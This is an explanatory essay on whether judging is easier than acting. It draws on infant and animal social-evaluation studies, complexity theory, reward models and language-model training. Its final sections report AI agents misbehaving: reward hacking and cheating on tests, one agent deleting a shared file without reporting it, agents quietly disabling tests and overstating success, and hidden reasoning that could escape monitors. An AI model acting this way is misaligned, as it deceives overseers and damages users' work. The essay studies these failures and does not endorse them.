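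Pepe and colleagues found that older infants expected the Helper to keep helping its old partner but had no such expectation about a stranger. If watching the Helper had made it seem generally sociable, the infants should have expected it to be friendly to anyone. Lindsey Powell, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues designed preregistered experiments of this kind to compare the association account with accounts based on character and on relationships. The results fit the relationship account best, although infants of 14 or 15 months may reason in ways that 6-month-olds do not.

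### A model that infers goals

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, explain the two-door show with a Bayesian model, which works backward from what characters do to what they probably want. It defines a helper as an agent whose goal is for another agent to reach its goal, and a hinderer as an agent whose goal is to prevent that. The observer then asks how likely the onlooker's action would be under each description:

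*P*(helper | action) = *P*(action | helper) *P*(helper) / *P*(action).

Suppose the infant first thinks an onlooker is equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer. A helper who knows which toy the puppet likes will open the door to that toy nine times out of ten, and a hinderer will do so one time in ten. If the onlooker opens that door, the probability that it is a helper rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it opens the other door, the probability falls to 0.1.

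If the onlooker was away while the puppet was choosing, it doesn't know which toy the puppet likes. A helper and a hinderer are then equally likely to open either door, so the probability stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if the puppet had only one toy to grasp, because grasping the only toy available doesn't show that the puppet prefers it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the experiment, in which infants had a preference in the first situation and none in the other two.

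The Bayesian model explains these results far more easily than an association between movement and interaction does. But it assumes more, because the observer must already have the concepts of goals, knowledge and helping. The model doesn't specify whether infants inherit those concepts or learn them. A Bayesian learner could acquire them from experience, and a connectionist network could begin with useful connections already in place. The success of either model is therefore weak evidence about whether early preferences are inherited.

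The model also doesn't explain why infants *like* helpers. It estimates the probability that someone is a helper, and the preference has to come from an additional assumption. An observer could make the same inference and choose the hinderer, as bonobos seem to do.

### Helpers, hinderers and other animals

Bonobos are among the closest living relatives of humans and are known for their tolerance. *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help* (Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare, 2018) reports four experiments with them. In the first three, which included an animated version of the hill test, the bonobos could tell the helper from the hinderer but preferred the hinderer. In the fourth, they chose a dominant character over a subordinate one. Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos are attracted to dominance, and that an animal that shoves another down a hill looks dominant.

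An inability to help can't explain the bonobos' choice. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, bonobos helped unfamiliar bonobos get food that was out of reach, even when they got no social contact in return. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, tested whether apes would pass a tool to a partner who needed it. Every pair of female bonobos sometimes did so without any benefit to the helper, but the only chimpanzee to do so was a mother who helped her daughter twice. With just six pairs, the difference between the species was not significant. Still, the evidence on helping, together with the bonobos' choice, suggests that an animal can help others without preferring those who help.

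Researchers have not found the bonobos' preference in monkeys. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, a 2025 study, used the same procedure with 12 macaques and found no preference. The monkeys also paid little attention to the films. If each of 12 animals makes one choice, at least 10 must choose the same character for the result to be statistically significant in a two-sided test. Even if 75% of macaques preferred one character, an experiment of that size would detect the preference only about 39% of the time.

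Like infants, dogs grow up in human homes and depend on people for food and company. Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2019), in *Do Dogs Prefer Helpers in an Infant-Based Social Evaluation Task?*, showed dogs a puppet show designed for infants, in which one shape helped and another hindered. The dogs preferred neither shape. They explored the hinderer for longer, but this depended partly on which shape played that role. If receiving help every day were enough to make any learner prefer helpers, the dogs should have preferred the helper. But they may not have seen a wooden shape as an agent. *Impact of the Dog–Human Bond on Canine Social Evaluation* (2023) found that dogs more attached to their owners had a stronger preference for people who behaved helpfully, so a dog's relationships may affect how it evaluates others.

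Capuchin monkeys behave more as Hamlin would expect. James Anderson and colleagues (2013) let capuchins watch two people exchange goods, and the monkeys then accepted food less often from a person who had taken without giving back. In a related experiment, they accepted food less often from someone who had refused to help another person. Later work found a similar bias in marmosets but not in Japanese macaques. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes comparable tests with apes. The apes watched one person give food to a beggar and another refuse, then chose whom to approach. An animal that avoids the stingy person may only be choosing the person more likely to feed it.

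| Animal | What it watched | Which character it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Bonobos | Animated hill test and other shows | The Hinderer |
| Tonkean macaques | Animated hill test | Neither |
| Dogs | Puppet show with shapes | Neither |
| Capuchins | People exchanging goods or asking for help | The person who reciprocated or had not refused help |

Most of these results come from one laboratory or a few animals, and such striking findings often look weaker after further research. Capuchins became famous for rejecting a poor reward when another monkey got a better one. But *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* cites a meta-analysis of 18 species that found no evidence of such an aversion overall, although the bonobos in its own study reacted badly to unequal rewards.

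Adult apes use tools, cooperate for food and pursue goals that no infant could, so the bonobos are some evidence that an animal can act capably without having humanlike social preferences. The bonobos still evaluated the characters, though by a different standard from humans. They distinguished the Helper from the Hinderer in all three experiments and clearly preferred one, so they are not evidence that an animal can act capably without evaluating others.

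The comparison with bonobos does not establish that humans evolved a liking for helpers after the two lineages separated. The infants in ManyBabies 4 showed no preference, like the dogs and macaques. The comparison is also between adult animals living in sanctuaries or zoos and human babies living in families. Because the two species grow up differently, a difference in their preferences need not be inherited.

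### How much experience comes before an early preference

A preference that appears by six months of age could still have been learned from many examples. By then, a baby that is awake for nine hours a day has had about 1,600 waking hours. At eight feeds a day, it has also been hungry, cried and received milk more than 1,400 times.

The same hours also give the infant practice in acting. By six months it has kicked, swatted and grasped thousands of times, and it can reach for what it wants. Even if infants learn to prefer helpers entirely from experience, this wouldn't show that judging is easier to learn than acting. To show that, researchers would need to know how many relevant experiences each ability takes. They have some evidence of this for action, since infants can learn to move a mobile within minutes, but almost none for social preferences.

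Infants probably combine inherited biases with learning. For instance, newborns might inherit a tendency to watch things that move together, then learn over months of watching that some people are worth approaching. Experience clearly contributes in some cases. Woo and colleagues describe a study in which infants of 6 to 12 months expected speakers of their native language to help others, but had no such expectation about speakers of a foreign one. Infants learn to recognize their native language through experience, so they must have learned whom to expect help from, whether or not they inherited a tendency to favor familiar people.

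Even Benton and Lapan's learning account depends on a desire for company that the network doesn't learn. In their account, infants prefer the Helper because it is likely to interact with them, but this is a reason to choose it only if they already want company. A learner without that desire could predict just as accurately from the same scenes which character would go on interacting, and have no reason to prefer either one.

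## Is judging easier than doing in general?

Beren Millidge's remark about children is the last of his five arguments, and the other four don't depend on studies of infants. If judging is inherently easier than doing, most learners should learn to judge before they learn to act, regardless of what they inherit or how they grow up.

Millidge's broadest argument comes from computer science, where checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. He also points out that AI developers get good results from small reward models, which are trained to score another model's outputs by how good people would find them. He adds that a judge in doubt loses little by assuming the worst, whereas someone trying to bring about a particular result has to handle uncertainty precisely. And many more adults criticize outcomes than achieve them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to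 Control* (2023) that human values must be "simple enough to be learned by children within a few years" (quoted in Mikhail Samin, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, 2023).

### Checking an answer and finding one

Suppose a host is deciding which of four people, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, to have to dinner. At least one of Ann, Ben and Cal must come. Ann won't come unless Ben or Dee does. Ben and Cal won't both come unless Dee does. If Ben and Dee both come, Ann must come too. Ann, Cal and Dee can't all come.

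A friend suggests inviting Ann and Dee. The host can check this list against the five conditions in seconds and confirm that it works. Finding a list that works is easy here too, since 6 of the 16 possible lists do, but the gap in difficulty between finding and checking grows with the size of the party. With 100 possible guests and 400 conditions of this kind, checking a list takes at most 1,200 look-ups. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible lists, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that tried a billion every second would need around 40 trillion years to try them all.

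Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT, because each condition mentions three people and the question is whether any list satisfies every condition. They sort such yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the length of the problem, *n*. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the dinner, the certificate is a guest list that satisfies every condition. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a certificate.

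The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If the answer were yes, the host could also find a list quickly by settling one guest at a time. The host would check whether some list with Ann on it works, keep her only if one does, and then settle each of the other guests in the same way.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. No known method for finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another is much faster than trying every group of 300. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. This problem, 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others are equivalent, so a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime,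 from a human or a machine.

Millidge writes that many theoretical results show that checking is easier than finding, giving mathematical proofs as his example. He is right if proofs can be any length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, although checking a formal proof is mechanical. But no mind has unlimited time, and the gap is only a conjecture for proofs of reasonable length. As Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), if P equaled NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

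Until October 2026, researchers also had a popular conjecture about the size of the gap. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, where *n* is now the number of guests and *c* is some fixed number above zero. Each extra guest would then multiply the work by a constant factor. OpenAI, and then Anthropic, proved the hypothesis false. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the puzzle, multiplied by

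2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>.

The fraction (log log *n*)/√(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden by the *O*, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million guests and reaches one half only at 2<sup>256</sup> guests, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat existing methods in practice. It also doesn't help with problems such as finding a salesman's shortest tour of *n* cities, where the best algorithms still take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Finding therefore still looks much harder than checking, but the standard minimum for the size of the gap in 3-SAT no longer holds.

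Even a proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on particular learners. It would concern the hardest cases of each problem as its size grows without limit, and Fortnow points out that ordinary software could still do well on the cases people care about. For example, in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers, but less than five years later, AI models find the proofs themselves.

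### When checking is hard

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people who believe checking a solution is easier than finding one have been thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. He offers the counterexample that anyone who can program can write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

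The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because it compares two different tasks. The programmer can choose which program to write, but the judge has to handle every program anyone could write. If both must answer the same question about the same program, judging can't be harder than doing, since the judge could always ignore the proposed answer and redo the work. A judge can also reject anything that is hard to assess. For example, a customer who orders a pile of sand at least six inches high, and can't tell whether the delivered pile is high enough, can ask for a bigger one.

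That works with an honest supplier, but Wentworth's deeper point is that checking becomes hard when someone is trying to get a bad product past the judge. Suppose a company buys software from a contractor it doesn't trust. The contractor needs to hide only one security hole, but the company has to be sure there are none. Mathematical tools can prove that code meets a specification, but writing a complete specification is often as much work as writing the code. However, the company can ask other experts to look for holes, and if they report one, the company can usually confirm it by using it to break in.

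The main disagreement is over how far this help extends. A weak judge with good advisers can supervise a much more capable worker if flaws are nearly always easy to recognize once somebody points them out. If many flaws are hard to recognize even then, the judge can't supervise the worker and may never find out how many flaws it has missed.

Even proofs, the standard example of easy checking, can be hard to check as people write them. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. He felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers instead. Checking is mechanical only after someone has written the proof in enough detail for a machine to follow.

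Millidge says that it is fairly easy to tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good and much harder to find a way of bringing it about. This is plausible if someone has already described the situation in full, but anyone judging a plan must first work out its consequences. For this reason, Samin objects that current models can evaluate the consequences people present to them, but that foreseeing the consequences of a more intelligent system's plan takes intelligence as well as an understanding of what people want.

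How hard it is to judge depends on what is being judged. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate, but telling whether a move in the middle of a game is good takes the same foresight as playing well. A player who could judge moves perfectly would hardly need any other skill. A typical position has only about 30 legal moves, so the player could evaluate each one and choose the best.

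Judging actions can therefore be much easier than choosing them only when there are too many options to check one by one. This is true for the host with 100 possible guests, but not for a shopper comparing ten refrigerators or an infant choosing between two puppets.

A judge's mistakes also do more harm when it has many options. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful but looks so good that the judge always gives it the top score. If the judge chooses from 10 random plans, the chance that they include such a plan is about 1%. If a powerful search supplies 10,000 plans, they will almost certainly include one, and the judge will choose a harmful plan even though it is right about 99.9% of plans and no one intended this result. Capable producers may also make mistakes that are harder to catch, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) found when language models checked the answers of weaker and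 stronger models.

Millidge accepts that a system may find and exploit errors in a reward model if developers train it to maximize the score without restraint, especially if the system is much larger than the reward model. His argument is mainly about new situations that nobody has designed to fool the judge. He may well be right that judgment degrades less than action in those situations, but the theory of checking and finding doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover learning in one setting and performing in another.

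### Caution and criticism

Millidge argues that uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting, because a judge who rejects everything unfamiliar will rarely approve a disaster. This holds when rejecting is safe, as it is for a toddler who refuses a strange berry. But a toddler who refused every new food would soon be malnourished, and a doctor who rejects every treatment with uncertain effects will lose patients that a bolder doctor would save. Caution also helps only if judges know when they are uncertain, since a judge who is confident and wrong has no reason to hesitate.

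An actor can also be cautious, by doing nothing. Millidge compares a judge who may abstain with an actor who must hit a target. If the judge had to pick the best of five risky operations, the judge would need to handle uncertainty about as precisely as the surgeon. Millidge acknowledges that assuming the worst is often a poor policy for an agent that needs to explore.

He argues from adult life that people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones, and that critics greatly outnumber people who get things done. The first point is fairly convincing for situations people are already in, but less so for plans. Residents of a damp, noisy building know they dislike it, but whoever approved the drawings probably thought they were good. The number of critics is weak evidence. Criticizing takes little effort and critics seldom suffer for being wrong, so there would be many of them even if most judged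 badly. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because journals don't expect reviewers to catch every error.

### Are values simple because children learn them?

Belrose and Pope argue that values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them, so each person must be able to learn them. Science and technology don't have this limit, because specialists can each learn a part. No single person has to understand how to make a computer, for example.

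Specialists do handle some hard questions about values, though. Most people know that theft is wrong, but they leave courts to settle who owns a disputed invention and ethics committees to decide which patient should get a scarce organ. Nearly everyone may learn a common core of values that covers familiar cases. Young children may not have learned all of it yet, since their moral judgments are still changing.

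The larger difficulty with the argument is that children learn some complex actions in the same few years as they learn some values. By the time they start school, they can use thousands of words in sentences they have never heard before, and can walk across a cluttered room without thinking about it. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the values come first.

Kolmogorov complexity can make the problem precise. *K*(*v*) is the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of human values, *v*. *K*(*v* | *b*, *e*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the child's brain, *b*, and experience, *e*. Quick learning is evidence, at most, that *K*(*v* | *b*, *e*) is small. *K*(*v*) could still be enormous, because the brain may already contain much of what the child appears to learn.

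A better version of the argument does not rely on children. Millidge observes that people write about values constantly, so a language model has plenty of material to learn them from. If so, values could be complex and still easy for such a model to learn, as English is. This argument depends on human writing, so it would not apply to a mind without access to that writing.

### Why a reward model can be small

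The apparent simplicity of reward models has a similar explanation. Developers often make one by adding a single layer to a large language model. As the model reads a text, it turns it into a long list of numbers, *h*. The added layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *r* is the score and *b* here is a constant. If *h* has 4,096 numbers, the layer has 4,097 adjustable values, on top of a model that may have billions. But those billions do most of the work of judging, because they turn the text into numbers from which the layer can read a score. An experienced wine taster can sum up a wine as "eight out of ten", and nobody infers from the shortness of the verdict that tasting is easy to learn.

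By the same measure, writing looks simple too. To pick the next word, a language model also computes weighted sums of *h*, one for each word in its vocabulary. With 100,000 words, that takes about 410 million adjustable values, a small part of a model with 7 billion. This final layer is bigger than the reward layer because it scores 100,000 options, while the reward layer scores one text.

Small reward layers show that a model that has learned to write already represents much of what people like and dislike in a text. This supports Millidge's claim that judgment is easy to add to a capable system. It doesn't support the claim that judgment comes first, because developers add the layer only after the model has learned to write. They then use the reward model's scores to train the writing model further, so the ability to write develops both before and after the reward model is built.

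### Learning to judge and act together

In an actor-critic system, the judge and the actor learn at the same time. The critic estimates *V*(*s*), the total reward the system can expect from situation *s* onward. The actor chooses what to do, with a tendency *H*(*s*, *a*) toward each action *a*. After an action that brings reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the system works out how much better or worse things went than the critic expected:

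*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

(Most versions also count later rewards for a little less.) Both parts then learn from the same error:

*V*(*s*) becomes *V*(*s*) + *αδ*, and *H*(*s*, *a*) becomes *H*(*s*, *a*) + *αδ*.

For example, a robot might get a reward of 1 for taking a biscuit from a cupboard, but first have to open the door, which brings no reward. All values and tendencies start at zero, and *α* is one half. On the first attempt, the robot happens to open the door and take the biscuit. Opening the door produces no error, because the critic's value for an open cupboard is still zero. Taking the biscuit produces an error of 1, so the value of an open cupboard and the tendency to take the biscuit both rise to 0.5. On the second attempt, opening the door produces a positive error because an open cupboard now has a value of 0.5, so the tendency to open the door begins to rise.

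| After attempt | Value of an open cupboard | Tendency to take the biscuit | Tendency to open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The robot learns to value an open cupboard one attempt before it becomes more likely to open one, which is the order Millidge describes. But the critic could learn this value only because the robot had already, by luck, opened the door and taken a biscuit. Every improvement in the robot's actions depends on a critic that can learn only from what the robot has already done.

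The critic also can't finish learning before the actor does, because *V* depends on how the actor behaves. If the robot drops half the biscuits it reaches for, an open cupboard is worth 0.5 to it. Once it stops dropping them, the same cupboard is worth 1, and the critic has to learn the new value. Similarly, a ladder is of little use to a baby who can't climb it.

The robot's designers decided that biscuits are worth 1, so the robot has this evaluation from the start and never has to learn it. If wanting counts as judging, then judging comes first in every system of this type, but only because the designers built it in. Designers could also train a critic on recordings of other robots before their own robot ever moves. They would have chosen that order, so it wouldn't be evidence of which task is easier.

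### Knowing values and adopting them

Evolution gave people the innate drives that designers would have to write for an AI. Steven Byrnes develops this point in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose and Pope describe parents as shaping children into kind adults with role models, rewards and punishments. Byrnes gives most of the credit to innate drives, and thinks crediting parents is almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He agrees with Belrose and Pope that these drives are probably simple, and guesses that the ones behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of code. But nobody knows what that code is, so its shortness doesn't help anyone trying to write it.

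Developers train reward models on the preferences of adults instead. Byrnes objects that those preferences differ from the drives, just as an adult's sense of humor differs from whatever innate reaction makes a baby laugh. Simple drives could grow into very complicated preferences. A chess program's reward can be as simple as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while its learned judgments of positions are far too detailed for anyone to write down. Byrnes allows that a reward model might capture adult preferences well, but argues that the simplicity of the drives gives no reason to expect it.

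He also says the essay's arguments would not apply to AI that learned by actor-critic methods and kept learning as it worked. Belrose disagrees and thinks they apply to almost any system that developers train by directly adjusting its internal workings.

Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that AI will be able to work out what people want, and says that this was never in dispute. He thinks the hard part is getting it to care. In his example from human evolution, natural selection favored people who left many descendants. People now understand this, but they want something else, and they still invented birth control. Samin gives the example of an alien child whose drives make it love sorting pebbles. Human parents could use rewards to teach it their language, and it might learn exactly what they approve of while still caring mainly about pebbles.

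Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument. He and Belrose were claiming that values are easy for a system both to learn and to connect to its decisions, not only that AI would know human values. They therefore expected that systems, as they become more capable, would adopt human values before they are able to destroy civilization. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, because evolution and AI training work too differently for the results of one to predict the results of the other.

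This reply makes the disagreement about what develops first, but the order in question is different from Millidge's. Pope's argument requires AI systems to be motivated by human values early, and the ability to judge well is not enough for that. Someone can judge well without being motivated to act accordingly, as when young children keep stickers that they think children should share. Most children share more as they grow up. This is encouraging for Pope's argument if the reason is learning, but less so if the reason is drives that a machine would lack.

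Good behavior in today's systems doesn't show which view is right either, because Soares and Samin also expect it. They think a system can do what its trainers reward for many reasons, only one of which is caring about what the trainers care about. Samin adds that nothing in training favors preserving a system's early values as it becomes more capable, since a smarter system can earn the same rewards while pursuing a wider range of goals. To test the two views against each other, researchers would need cases where the system can tell that earning the trainers' approval requires a different action from doing what the trainers value.

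## What language models show

Researchers can save copies of a language model as it learns and test each copy as often as they like, which nobody can do with a child. This makes language models the one non-biological case where we can measure the order of learning in some detail.

Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous amount of human text. The model can then continue almost any text. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and tasks such as programming. This turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

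### Moral words and moral meaning

Few studies have used training checkpoints to find when moral abilities develop, and they mostly examine what a model represents, not what it does. The most detailed, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), tested 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each of the model's 16 layers. Each probe used the numbers its layer computes to tell which of two kinds of sentence the model had read. The table gives the step at which the probes first averaged 70% accuracy across the layers. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier based only on which words the sentence contains.

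| What the probe had to tell apart | Example | Step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive and negative descriptions | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Good and bad acts that depend on context | Lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
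| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The order in which the abilities appear exactly matches the last column. The more a probe could learn from the words alone, the sooner it succeeded. Evaluation appears to come before grammar, but Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading more into the order than this match. The order of the last two abilities is also uncertain. In four random splits of the context sentences, the ability tested with them appeared at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so it came after grammar in two of the four.

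A second test gives better evidence that the model had learned something about moral meaning. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of context sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the words that indicated the answer. In the fully trained model, the probe was right 85% of the time, against 60% for a classifier that used only the words. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 55%, about chance, to 67% at step 2,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, where it leveled off. By then the model had been trained on less than 1% of its total training text.

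Moral meaning appears early in a model's training, but not by a child's standards. After 1,000 steps, the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need more than 200 years to hear as much.

The study also can't show that judging comes before acting, because all four of its tests, including the one on grammar, measure judging. Writing is the closest thing to action for a model in pretraining, and no probe measured how well the model wrote. A successful probe shows only that a distinction can be read from the model's internal activations, and the model may not use it.

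Other studies also find that moral distinctions form in pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines 37 early checkpoints of the same model and finds that the layout of its moral concepts takes shape early, then changes gradually. An earlier run of that analysis showed sudden jumps, but the random numbers used in probing had caused them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can separate moral content from social norms before post-training, and that post-training rearranges these distinctions but doesn't create them.

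It is less clear which components of a model are specific to morality. A component that affects whether a model calls a theft wrong might respond to moral content, to any breach of a norm, including bad manners, or just to the word "wrong". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) controls for these possibilities in 14 open models, using sentences about etiquette and prudence that human annotators rated as barely moral (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral sentences). Studies without such controls may be measuring when something broader than moral judgment develops.

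### Recognizing harm and refusing to help with it

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) comes closer to comparing judgment with action on the same content. It tracks whether OLMo-3, a later model in the same family, recognizes harmful requests and whether it refuses them, across 25 checkpoints.

The study uses cosine similarity to measure how closely a model's internal directions at each checkpoint match those of the finished model. The similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For moral content, it was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 during pretraining. Post-training then turned the moral directions by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there. The mechanism that determines whether the model refuses had only a weak precursor in pretraining, with a similarity of 0.155 to its final form.

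In this model, the representation of harm developed long before refusal, which is the order Millidge describes. But the developers chose that order by training the model to predict text first and to refuse afterward, so little in its earlier training encouraged a mechanism for refusal to develop. Including refusals from the first week of pretraining might well change the timing.

Moral judgment may appear early in language models because their training data contains so much writing about values. Knowing what people think of betrayal helps a model predict the next word after someone betrays a friend, so the model learns to predict judgments that people have already made. A network trained only on recordings of robot arms would learn to grip long before it learned anything about betrayal, but that would not show that minds in general learn to act first.

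*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tried to trace moral answers to their sources by searching the training data of OLMo-2-32B for text that matched the model's output. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and only 2.8% from post-training. This is only limited evidence that the moral answers originate in pretraining, because pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text and would probably supply most of the matches for answers on other topics too. The matches were also concentrated in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions.

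A cleaner test would be to remove moral language from the pretraining text and see when moral judgment appears. If it still appeared early, that would be some evidence that judging is easy to learn even without millions of worked examples. I expect it would appear much later.

### How well agents now act

In 2024, Millidge reasonably assumed that AI agents struggle. Language models already contained a good deal of knowledge about what people want, but agents built from them often failed at tasks of a few steps. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the assumption no longer holds for software.

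Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest simulated corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, in all 12 attempts and without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The conditions were favorable, since AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, breaking into a network takes a long chain of actions, each depending on what the last one revealed.

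Agents can also do some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

In both cases, a program can check the result, so developers can reward success automatically and give an agent practice on a huge scale. If agents have improved most where results are easy to judge, that gives Millidge some indirect support. But the program does the judging in such training, so the agent's progress doesn't show that the agent itself learned to judge first. The simple contrast between models that judge well and agents that can't act is also much weaker than it was.

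### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Capable agents still do things that they seem to recognize as wrong, as children do when they keep stickers they think they should share. The most common example is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored to get a high score without doing the task.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, each tested in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

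| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real, even between models from one company. Google's two models are nearly 55 points apart. A much poorer understanding of what cheating is seems unlikely to explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so much more, although Gray Swan's scores alone can't rule that out.

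A cheating rate is evidence of a judgment-behavior gap only if the agent knows that it is cheating. Explicit rules make that knowledge more likely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%, with models looking up published solutions, for instance. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. Unclear rules may therefore have caused much of the original cheating. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

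An agent's written reasoning can show more directly that it knew an action was prohibited. AISI used an automated monitor to read what models wrote and did during its cyber tests, and counted it as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

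Language models also act against their own judgment in ordinary work, though not often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

An agent that can't fix a program can still leave the test alone and report that the test fails, which takes no skill beyond what it has already shown. So these agents were able to act well, but their tendency to act on the rule was too weak when following it would have left the task unfinished.

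Other agents' behavior can weaken that tendency further. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents instead saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated.

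Written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what a model knows. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that reasons this way could knowingly break a rule without writing anything that shows it knew, and researchers would then have to look for the judgment in the model's internal activity.

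### How far value training carries over

If a model can already judge what is right, developers might need only a little training to make it act accordingly. Several experiments from 2026 tested how far such training carries over to situations it didn't cover.

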